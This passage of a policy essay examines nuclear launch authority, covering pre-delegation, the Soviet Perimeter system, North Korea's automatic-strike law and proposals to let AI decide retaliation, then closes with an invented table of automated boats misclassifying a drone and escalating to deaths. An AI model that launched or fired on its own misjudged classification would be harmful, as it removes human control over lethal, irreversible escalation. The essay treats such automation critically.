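Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. But Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon around 1960, reports in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed similar authority down to his own subordinates. Felt's headquarters in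 Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days. Ellsberg's account depends largely on his memory of conversations, but the problem it identifies is real, because the argument for delegating to Felt in case Washington could not reach him also applied to subordinates Felt might be unable to reach.

Under these instructions a person still had to decide whether to attack. The head of SAC was in some ways better placed than the president to doubt a warning, because he understood the sensors and his staff could telephone other command posts. But he knew much less about politics, and if he were cut off from Washington, he could not tell whether the president was dead or merely unreachable, or whether the two governments had been about to settle. He could have refused to order an attack, but his instructions covered this situation, so he would have had to justify holding back.

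### Later presidents

Ten days after John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in force. Johnson approved an almost identical version in March 1964, then publicly denied that any such authority existed when Barry Goldwater, his opponent in that year's election, raised the subject. Bundy suggested a statement to protect Johnson from a charge of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

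A general rule can overlook important differences between attacks. According to minutes of a White House meeting in October 1968, the standing plan for the president's death or disappearance during an attack called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers thought this dangerous, and he agreed to allow smaller responses against one country and to require a conventional response to a conventional attack. By then, American generals had held some form of advance authority for more than a decade.

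There is little evidence about later years. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that versions of pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and presumed they were still in effect. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements survived. A White House official would not comment.

### Locks and orders in 1962

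A *permissive action link* is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code, which a higher headquarters keeps. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, after members of Congress had toured NATO bases and seen allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with only one American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off.

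A coded lock prevents a subordinate from firing a weapon even if he is willing to disobey orders. Pre-delegating authority over a locked weapon is therefore useless unless the subordinate also has the code or can get it. Throughout the Cold War, the US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles and instead required several officers to act together. Blair claimed in 2004 that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes would not delay a launch. The air force later denied this.

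The locks did not necessarily put the president in control either. According to Blair, the American and Russian military commands each held all the codes needed for an all-out attack. The locks could stop a captain or a colonel from firing alone, but not the headquarters that held the codes.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy also used an order to take authority back. The United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey and 30 in Italy, and launching them required both American and local officers. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy told the Pentagon to make sure the crews would not fire without his specific authorization, even if the Soviets attacked them. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, replied that the Joint Chiefs considered their existing orders sufficient, according to the transcript of the recorded meeting in Ernest May and Philip Zelikow's *The Kennedy Tapes* (1997). Nitze also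 explained that an attack on the Jupiters would trigger NATO's European defence plan, which meant nuclear war.

Kennedy insisted on a new message because he thought that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviets might destroy a few missiles in Turkey in return, and he did not want that to start a general war. The crews in Turkey and Italy could not know this. The Joint Chiefs then told the American officers there to destroy the weapons or make them unusable if anyone tried to fire them without permission. This order removed a choice the crews would have had to make under attack and with almost no information, and it gave Kennedy time to decide whether an attack on them was a limited reprisal.

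General Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, apparently had similar advance authority. A draft order of 8 September 1962, which Malinovsky never signed, would have let Pliyev use Luna nuclear missiles if American troops were landing and he could not get instructions from Moscow. Gribkov describes the draft in *Operation ANADYR* (1994). The draft closely resembled Eisenhower's instructions, which also gave a senior officer on the spot authority to respond to a defined attack if communications failed.

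If Gribkov is right, Pliyev was first given spoken permission and then, within a few months, expressly forbidden on 27 October, and he may not always have been certain which order applied. While the permission stood, he could have deliberated or refused. He would have known more than Moscow about the fighting on the beaches, but much less about what Khrushchev and Kennedy were offering each other. The ban left the decision to Khrushchev, but only if everyone in Cuba obeyed it, and two of Pliyev's generals shot down an American plane that same day without permission.

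The American and Soviet governments both took back some of their subordinates' authority once nuclear war seemed possible. This is evidence that leaders who wrote or inherited general permissions in calmer times did not trust those permissions in a crisis. But it isn't conclusive, because Kennedy did not change the authority held by Strategic Air Command (SAC).

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners began developing Perimeter in 1974 because they feared that an American attack would kill the country's leaders and cut their communications before they could retaliate. *Dead Hand* is a common nickname for the system, but writers also use it for a fully automatic version and for the whole Soviet approach to retaliation. People who disagree about whether the Dead Hand exists are therefore sometimes talking about different things. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, prefers to use the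 term for the whole approach.

The ordinary Soviet launch procedure had a strong check. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book that Podvig edited, explains that the *supreme commander*, the national leader in his military role, could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To launch a first strike, he and the defence minister would have had to get officers to create the signal by hand, so he could not start a war alone. But this centralized arrangement could also prevent retaliation if American warheads killed him before he gave an order.

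Perimeter supplied another route. The table combines the chapter's account with those of Blair and the journalist David Hoffman.

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | In a crisis, the leader gives advance permission to retaliate, and the General Staff sends a command post part of the unlock codes | People in Moscow |
| Detection | Sensors register the ground shock, light, radiation or air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Machines |
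| Contact check | Equipment finds that the links to the leadership are dead | Machines |
| Decision | Duty officers in a deep bunker see that the conditions are met and launch the command rockets | People, in most accounts |
| Relay | The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes | Machines |
| Launch | Surviving missiles receive the signal and fire | Machines |

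*Command rockets* carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. According to the chapter, they could broadcast for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could launch without any action by their crews. Blair adds that missiles on trucks would also fire automatically.

American intelligence saw part of the system at work on 13 November 1984. In Blair's account, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East. *What Is the Dead Hand System*, an article by the Russian news outlet RBC, places the command rocket's launch near Polotsk in Belarus. In both versions the relay and the launch worked, but the test did not demonstrate an automatic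 decision to retaliate, because people started the exercise and there were no nuclear explosions to detect. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985.

### The officers in the bunker

In an interview posted on Daily Kos (2009), an American political blog, Hoffman described three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground. They could launch the command rockets if three conditions on a checklist were met: the leadership had switched the system on, all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

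Other writers describe the bunker crew differently. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes a single man in the bunker. Blair mentions only a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and says everything else was automated.

Whether the officers were there to make a decision or to complete a procedure matters more than how many there were. Valery Yarynich, a colonel, thought they could decide. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), the army had given him the job of perfecting Perimeter when the system was in trouble. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* (Beudot) cites Hoffman's book, in which Yarynich calls the bunker crew a "last layer of sanity". He believed they might refuse to fire because there would be little point if half the world was already in ruins. Hoffman was less hopeful, thinking a well-drilled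 crew would naturally press the button.

Hoffman is probably right about the crew's training, because an army that wanted officers to reconsider is unlikely to have given them a three-item checklist. But the checklist did not physically force them to act, so Yarynich is right that they could have stopped. They also would not have had to answer a missile alarm within minutes, because the explosions would already have happened. Further strikes might still have destroyed more of the Soviet missiles, but a false radar reading could not have hurried the crew.

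The Perimeter crew would have had little basis for doubting their instruments, since they were underground and out of contact. If the sensors worked, the crew would know that at least one nuclear weapon had exploded in the Soviet Union and that nobody in Moscow was answering. They could not tell from this alone who had attacked, whether it was a single accidental explosion or a full strike, or whether a surviving leader was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

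Perimeter also bypassed missile crews across the country, who could otherwise have stopped a mistaken order by waiting for confirmation. Beudot, citing Hoffman, reports that in exercises many Soviet missile officers telephoned headquarters to check that a launch order was genuine. When an alert once went out by accident, all but one of the officers did nothing or called to confirm it. Beudot treats this hesitation as a weakness that Perimeter corrected, but it was also a safeguard, and it is better documented than most stories of officers who refused to fire.

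Perimeter also changed the leader's own responsibility. Beudot argues that it helped Soviet leaders who dreaded ordering a nuclear strike, including Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country when development began. The leader would only have had to give conditional permission, perhaps while still hoping that no attack would come. That choice may well be easier than ordering the deaths of millions, and it could come early enough in a crisis for a calm discussion. Supporters say the system could also spare him from having to launch on warning, but he might die after activating it, before he could change his mind.

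### Was there a fully automatic version?

Soviet designers considered at least two ways to remove the officers. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes one that used a timer. The leader would start the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch unless the system received an order to stop within a set period. In effect this put a human on the loop, since the leader could cancel the launch after a false alarm but did not have to give a further order for it to go ahead. The Soviets rejected the plan because they might not have been able to stop the countdown.

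In the other design, seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), that he and his staff had designed it. His institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and Surikov said that the sensor trigger "was never realized".

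Korobushin himself told Hines and colleagues almost the opposite in December 1992. He said that Russia had a system that would automatically launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre was gone, with no need for anyone to press a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was normally switched off and that commanders would activate it only in a crisis.

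Parts of Danilevich's interview support each version. He first described a command rocket that launched after seismic sensors had detected a massive attack, and said the Americans had built the same thing earlier. When the interviewer objected that somebody had to press a button in the American system, Danilevich agreed. Asked later about fully automatic retaliation, he called it "a dangerous business because automation is automation" and said the Soviets had considered and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

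Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces and had worked on their control systems, so his statement deserves weight. But it was recorded in notes, not on tape, and he was explaining why an American plan to strike Soviet leaders would have been futile, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. He may also have meant only that no missile crew had to press a button, which agrees with the other accounts. Surikov is more persuasive because he had less to gain. He was admitting that the army had rejected his own design, and he named the people who rejected it.

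Hoffman and the 2001 chapter also conclude that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation but dropped them. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both drew on Yarynich and the chapter also relied on Blair. The Soviets most likely automated nearly everything except the decision to launch the command rockets. Horowitz notes that accounts still disagree about whether the Soviets ever fully deployed Perimeter.

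### Perimeter today

The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in a 2011 interview that Perimeter existed and was on duty. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, quotes him as saying that its rockets could carry a retaliation order to launchers that Moscow could not otherwise reach. In that statement he describes a backup means of communication but does not say who would give the order.

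In September 2026 three news organizations published investigations of a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. One of them, the Danish outlet Danwatch, used procurement records to show that large amounts of building material had gone there between 2018 and 2024, according to *Russia Has Modernized the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Yesina, 2026), an article in a Russian government newspaper. Many commentators concluded that Russia had brought the Dead Hand back, but Podvig replied that Russia had never switched it off. He accepts that the centre was significantly upgraded, but sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed.

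Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernized system can retaliate without a final human decision once somebody has activated it in the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government, and building records can't show whether a person or a machine makes the decision inside the mountain. If the developer is right, the last chance for a person to hesitate would come at activation, before any warhead had exploded. One developer's statement is not enough to establish this, but Podvig's lack of evidence for a change does not rule it out.

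### The American command rockets

The United States had its own command rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, from the 1960s until 1991. Some Minuteman missiles carried a transmitter in place of a warhead and would have broadcast a recorded order to American forces in an emergency. As the interviewer reminded Danilevich, somebody had to launch the rocket. Bomber and missile crews who heard the message still had to carry it out, whereas Perimeter's signal could fire a silo missile directly.

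The nearest American counterpart to the bunker crew was a general and his staff aboard an SAC aircraft. From 1961 to 1990, SAC always had such an aircraft in the air, ready to take over if an attack destroyed its headquarters. Blair called the American arrangements a version of the doomsday machine with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The United States had to trust more people with the power to retaliate, but the general could radio any other commanders who had survived, so he had a better chance of discovering a mistake than the three officers in the bunker with their checklist.

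### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea announced its arrangement publicly in a law adopted on 8 September 2022, which gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. The law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack places the command and control system for those forces "in danger". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that the strike would follow an operation plan "decided in advance". 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) treats the law's rules on command as a balancing act.

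Lincoln Daily News' *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* connects the clause to Kim's fear that an enemy would begin a war by killing him. South Korea has openly planned for such strikes, using conventional weapons.

Nobody outside North Korea knows what "automatically" means in practice. *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a paper from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, compares the clause to Perimeter and says North Korea will probably try to build something similar in the long term. For now the clause more likely means pre-delegation. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, but deciding whether a command system is in "danger" takes judgement, and in a crisis an officer would probably have to decide. The law would require him not to wait, even if his only evidence were a dead telephone line and reports of explosions in Pyongyang.

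The condition is also much looser than the ones reported for Perimeter, which required nuclear explosions and a complete loss of contact. In North Korea, a conventional missile strike on a communications bunker might be enough. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. The clause could even override Kim, because the attack only has to endanger his command. He might be alive in a shelter and ready to accept a ceasefire while an officer who could not reach him carried out the plan.

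## The case for automatic retaliation, and the cost of accidents

North Korea published its law, warning its enemies that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. An automatic response could deter a nuclear first strike in the same way, because an enemy would gain much less by killing the few people who can order a reply.

How much automation adds to deterrence depends on how likely retaliation already was. Suppose an attacker would gain G if nobody retaliated and lose L if somebody did, and it estimates the chance of retaliation at r. It has reason to attack only if (1 − r) × G is greater than r × L, or equivalently if r is below G ÷ (G + L). If L is 99 times G, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it, and raising the chance from 90 to 99 per cent makes no difference. Automation would matter mainly against an attacker that thought it could prevent retaliation almost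 completely, or one so desperate that it had little left to lose.

Assured retaliation could also free a leader from having to launch on warning. If he knows that his country will hit back even after his death, he can wait to see whether anything explodes. Valery Yarynich, the colonel who worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* magazine in 2009 that the system existed to avoid a tragic mistake. That would help explain why the Soviet Union never announced the system. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy, but it can reassure the leader who owns it. (The Soviet military also kept nearly everything else secret.)

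Yarynich's argument is the best one for Perimeter, because the system would give the leader a longer pause before the first explosion in return for a shorter one afterwards. But the leader would have to trust the system enough to wait while his radars showed missiles approaching, and nobody knows whether a Soviet leader would have done so. The argument also works only if the system waits for nuclear explosions, because a machine that fires when sensors report incoming missiles would itself be launching on a doubtful warning.

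### When the warning lasts six minutes

The best-known American proposal is a machine that would act on warning. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons are leaving the president too little time to decide. They quote an engineer at RAND, an American research institute, who says a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. A Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container and could fire from a cargo ship, a train or a lorry. An enemy might use such weapons first, to destroy parts of the American command system before the main attack.

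Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president could decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. In Blair's timeline, the president needs about ten minutes to hear his options, so a missile that arrived in six would land during the briefing. If such missiles became the main threat, the president might have no time to deliberate even without automation.

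Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin are more hedged in the article itself. They present automation as the last of four options and say that the choice among them is not the main concern. The United States could instead build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles onto roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which Lowther and McGiffin call contrary to American values. Or it could place fast missiles near its rivals, so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin concede that even automation might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", partly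 because a computer cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answers that most of the new Russian weapons do not shorten the warning time. The Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres after a missile releases it, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ICBM warhead and so gives the president more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could devastate a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters, inland in Nebraska. Submarines near the coast could hit Washington with cruise missiles, but dozens of Soviet submarines could have done that during the Cold War.

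O'Brien is right about these weapons, but he does not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile, which is the source of the six-minute figure. If that figure is correct, a surprise attack could kill the president and destroy many of the ICBMs, but not the submarines at sea, and somebody could order them to retaliate hours or days later. Short warning is therefore a reason to make sure that a late response is possible, which does not require responding instantly.

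Several of O'Brien's alternatives would do this, including more mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight and so stay airborne longer. He also mentions the letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister writes sealed instructions for each missile submarine's captain to open if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter is a form of pre-delegation, but the captain can spend days trying to find out what has happened before opening it.

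O'Brien also doubts that a computer would have good enough information. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but Go players can see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, the enemy would be feeding false data to some sensors and perhaps destroying others. O'Brien does want computers to help analysts sort intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a Soviet base known to store nuclear warheads, and of it unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected the two until January 1963.

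### Throwing out the steering wheel

A government's threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is fairly believable. Its threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory is much less believable, because it would probably be destroyed in return. Automating the launch might make even that threat believable.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains the case for automatic retaliation with the game of chicken, which the economist Thomas Schelling applied to nuclear crises in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other can see that they will crash unless he swerves. Political scientists call this *tying hands*, which means making a threat believable by giving up the freedom not to carry it out.

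The table gives some illustrative values, with the first driver's result before the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the second driver is sure that the first will swerve, he should go straight. Let q be the chance that the first driver goes straight. Going straight is then worth (1 − q) − 100q to the second driver, and swerving is worth −q. The two are equal when q is 1 per cent, so he should swerve if q is any higher, even if he isn't certain that the steering wheel is gone.

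Schelling made a similar point with the example of two mountain climbers roped together, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the same paper. Neither climber would believe the other's threat to jump. But if one moves closer to the edge, he might slip and kill them both, so the other may give in to get him to step back.

Leaders have other ways to raise the risk. They can stake their reputation on a public threat, put missiles on high alert or give officers authority to fire. In each case a person still has to decide to launch. The enemy can hope that this person will hold back, whereas a computer would launch as programmed, however disastrous the result.

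The steering wheel comparison is inexact because people have to switch an automated system on and can usually switch it off again. If the leader keeps the ability to switch it off, the enemy can hope that he will. If he gives up that ability to make the threat more convincing, he cannot stop the machine after a false alarm. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Horowitz points out that leaders generally try not to commit themselves in this way because they want to control whether a conflict escalates.

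### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030, in which the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Britain has a duty to help defend Estonia as a fellow NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

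In the non-automated version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian artificial intelligence would launch a weapon as soon as early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

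Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured how credible the threat was. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose crossing it, which measured how well the threat worked. Finally, they estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
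|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 |
| Threats shown | One of the two | One of the two, without the sentence on who makes the final decision | Both, in random order, worded as in Study 2 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
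| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | Slightly higher, but not significantly | Higher with automation; support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In Study 1, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9 per cent of those who read the other version. But 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, whichever threat they read. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. It had no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because a nuclear threat of either kind was already so alarming.

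The rise in the perceived risk of a mistake makes the result harder to interpret. People have a reason to obey a threat only if obeying makes them safer. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line and by more than 13 points if it did not. Holding back therefore lowered the perceived risk no more with the machine than with Putin, yet people were more willing to hold back when facing the machine. Some may have thought that giving in would end the crisis sooner and get the machine switched off. Others may have found the machine frightening.

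The MPs' answers are also puzzling because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer was in charge, but were less willing to cross the line when it was. After reading a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, they gave an average estimate of 34 per cent. An explicit nuclear threat raised their estimate a little, and automation added almost nothing.

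Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that a machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. Its *p*-value is about 0.02, so a difference at least that large would occur about 2 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. The MPs answered three main questions, and if these were independent, chance alone would produce a result this strong on at least one of them about 6 per cent of the time.

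The biggest limit on all three studies is that participants knew the machine was real and switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would find this very hard to prove. It would not show its program to an enemy who might find a weakness in it, and it would be tempted to bluff, because a convincing lie would give it the advantage without the danger. To make its claim more believable, it could stage a test, stake its reputation on a public announcement or let foreign spies find evidence. The game of chicken suggests that a small suspicion that the machine is real could be enough, but nobody has tested how people react to a claim they only half believe.

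The experiments are also better evidence about blackmail than about deterring a nuclear attack. Russia was the invader in the scenario and was threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Lowther and McGiffin want a machine that would retaliate after an enemy launched, and an enemy would expect that response from a human president too. Automation may therefore add less to the threat of retaliation than it added to Putin's threat in the scenario.

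Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects they found "meaningful but modest", which seems fair. They have shown that an automated threat can frighten some people into backing down when the machine clearly exists, but they do not recommend building such a machine.

### When accidents outweigh deterrence

An automated system could deter some deliberate attacks and still make nuclear war more likely if it fired by mistake often enough. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate the tradeoff.

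Suppose that the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.5 per cent a year when people control retaliation, and that an automated system cuts it to 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that the system receives one serious false alarm every ten years on average, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of getting past all its checks and causing a launch. Accidents then add 0.1 × 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent a year. The total risk rises from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, so the system adds more risk than it removes.

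If the government switched the system on only in a crisis, for 1 per cent of the time, and false alarms were spread evenly over the years, accidents would add only 0.005 per cent a year. The total would fall to about 0.2 per cent, and the system would prevent far more wars than it caused. This assumes that it still deterred just as many attacks, even though it would be off during a surprise attack on an ordinary day.

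| | Deliberate attack, per year | Accidental launch, per year | Total, per year | Chance of war over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People control retaliation | 0.5% | Not counted | 0.5% | About 22% |
| Automated, always on | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | About 30% |
| Automated, on 1% of the time, alarms spread evenly | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.205% | About 10% |
| Automated, on 1% of the time, alarms 60 times as frequent in a crisis | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | About 22% |

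The last row shows that alarms in a crisis would cancel the whole benefit if they came at a rate of six a year while the system was on, or one every two months. That is 60 times the assumed rate for ordinary days, but only about twice the real rate in 1979 and 1980, when NORAD held four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months of peace. At NORAD's rate, the system would do more harm than good if more than about 11 per cent of alarms got past its checks.

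A crisis could easily push up both numbers. Aircraft stray, forces move and governments test or exercise their missiles, so sensors have more to misread. A system that took the political situation into account would also start from a higher prior probability of attack, and so need less evidence to fire. Switching the machine on only in a crisis therefore limits the danger much less than one would expect from the figure of 1 per cent.

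The comparison so far has favoured human control by assuming that people never launch by mistake. Suppose that a president with a launch-on-warning policy would wrongly fire in response to 2 per cent of serious false alarms. That would raise the annual risk under human control by 0.2 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, the same as for the machine that is always on. If Yarynich was right that a guaranteed response would persuade leaders to wait, automation would reduce the risk of a mistaken human launch. That benefit would disappear if the leader also kept the option to launch on warning.

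The kind of signal that triggers the system matters even more. A false radar track cannot set off a machine that acts only after it detects nuclear explosions and loses all contact with the capital. An accident would require something like a real explosion, perhaps of a terrorist's bomb or one of the country's own weapons, together with a breakdown in communications. Such a machine might cause very few accidents, but it could not respond before the enemy's missiles land, as Lowther and McGiffin want. Their system would have to act on a warning, so any false alarm that its checks missed could set it off.

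With the original numbers, the always-on system breaks even if 3 per cent of false alarms get past its checks. Engineers would have to distinguish a system that lets through 5 per cent of false alarms from one that lets through less than 3 per cent. By the rule of three, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 3 per cent, they would need to see the system reject about 100 serious false alarms in a row, which would take about 1,000 years at one alarm a decade. They could simulate alarms instead, but only the kinds they had thought of.

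Horowitz thinks that estimates of this risk depend partly on how people view *normal accident theory*, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. People who think the Cold War stayed cold mostly by luck will expect automation to add more such accidents, while those who credit careful planning and training will think the risk manageable. Enemies might also hack the system or corrupt its training data.

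If two rivals each installed an always-on system with these failure rates, the yearly risk of an accidental launch would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.5. Deterrence would have to improve a great deal to make up for that, and a mistaken launch by one system would be the signal the other was designed to respond to.

### Who would want such a system

Automation most benefits a government that doubts it could retaliate otherwise. Horowitz argues that the more confidence states have in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use artificial intelligence in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. A country with submarines safely at sea can retaliate without hurrying, so automation would add a risk of accidents and very little deterrence. He thinks this may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for automation. He expects highly vulnerable nuclear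 powers, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to find it more tempting.

The Soviet Union fits this theory only if confidence means confidence in the chain of command as well as in the weapons. It had thousands of warheads, many on submarines and mobile launchers, but its leaders feared that nobody would be alive to order their use. Russia today also has a large arsenal, and Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional forces being weaker than America's.

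A government confident in its second-strike forces could still have reasons to automate retaliation. Horowitz notes that dictators may prefer machines to officers they do not trust to obey. A government might also want an automated threat for blackmail, as in the Estonian scenario, even if its submarines were safe. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, but they expect this to reduce mainly the defensive reasons for automation.

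Drones that can follow mobile missile launchers and underwater sensors that can track submarines through narrow waters could also weaken that confidence. Horowitz doubts that either will soon make a disarming strike practical, because launchers can move before a missile reaches them and covering the sea would take an enormous number of sensors. But a government might automate retaliation out of fear before anyone could find its submarines.

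Horowitz says the coming years will test his theory. If he is right, the states most tempted to automate will be those with the fewest secure weapons. They will probably also have the fewest satellites and radars to check whether an alarm is false.

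## Conventional forces that respond automatically in a nuclear crisis

A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons can still lose time to think if its conventional forces respond automatically. Its drones, ships, air defences or cyber systems might return fire and start a battle before its leaders know of any incident. The leaders could still deliberate before using nuclear weapons, but by then they might be responding to many deaths instead of the loss of one drone.

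Navies already use automatic fire in a limited form. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at an incoming missile without a human command, because the crew may have only seconds to react. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The accident did not escalate, because nobody died and the ships were on the same side.

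Automated cyber defenses could respond even faster. Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would block cyberattacks and could automatically strike back at their source. He objected that attackers often disguise their location, so the program might hit a bystander.

### An encounter between two automated fleets

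Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis over an island. Each has sent uncrewed boats, with crewed warships some way behind. Both sides have programmed their boats to fire on anything that is probably about to attack, and on any vessel that takes part in an attack on their own side. The times below are invented, but they suit missiles travelling 20 to 60 kilometres.

| Minutes | Step | What happens |
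|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Detection | One of B's boats detects a small aircraft flying low towards it. It is a surveillance drone that A has sent to take photographs |
| 0:20 | Classification | B's software compares the drone's speed, height and radio signals with stored examples and puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent. B's commanders lowered the threshold for firing from 95 to 85 per cent when the crisis began |
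| 0:30 | First shot | B's boat fires a missile and destroys the drone |
| 1:00 | Return fire | A's network has recorded the missile and the loss, and A's nearest boat fires two missiles at B's boat |
| 2:30 | Spread | One missile sinks B's boat. B's other boats fire on A's boats and on a crewed destroyer that has been relaying their data |
| 6:00 | First deaths | A missile hits the destroyer and kills 20 sailors |
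| 10:00 | Regional reports | Officers ashore on both sides learn that fighting has begun |
| 20:00 | Reports to the capitals | A's president hears that B has attacked a destroyer. B's president hears that A has sunk a boat and that B's forces defended themselves |

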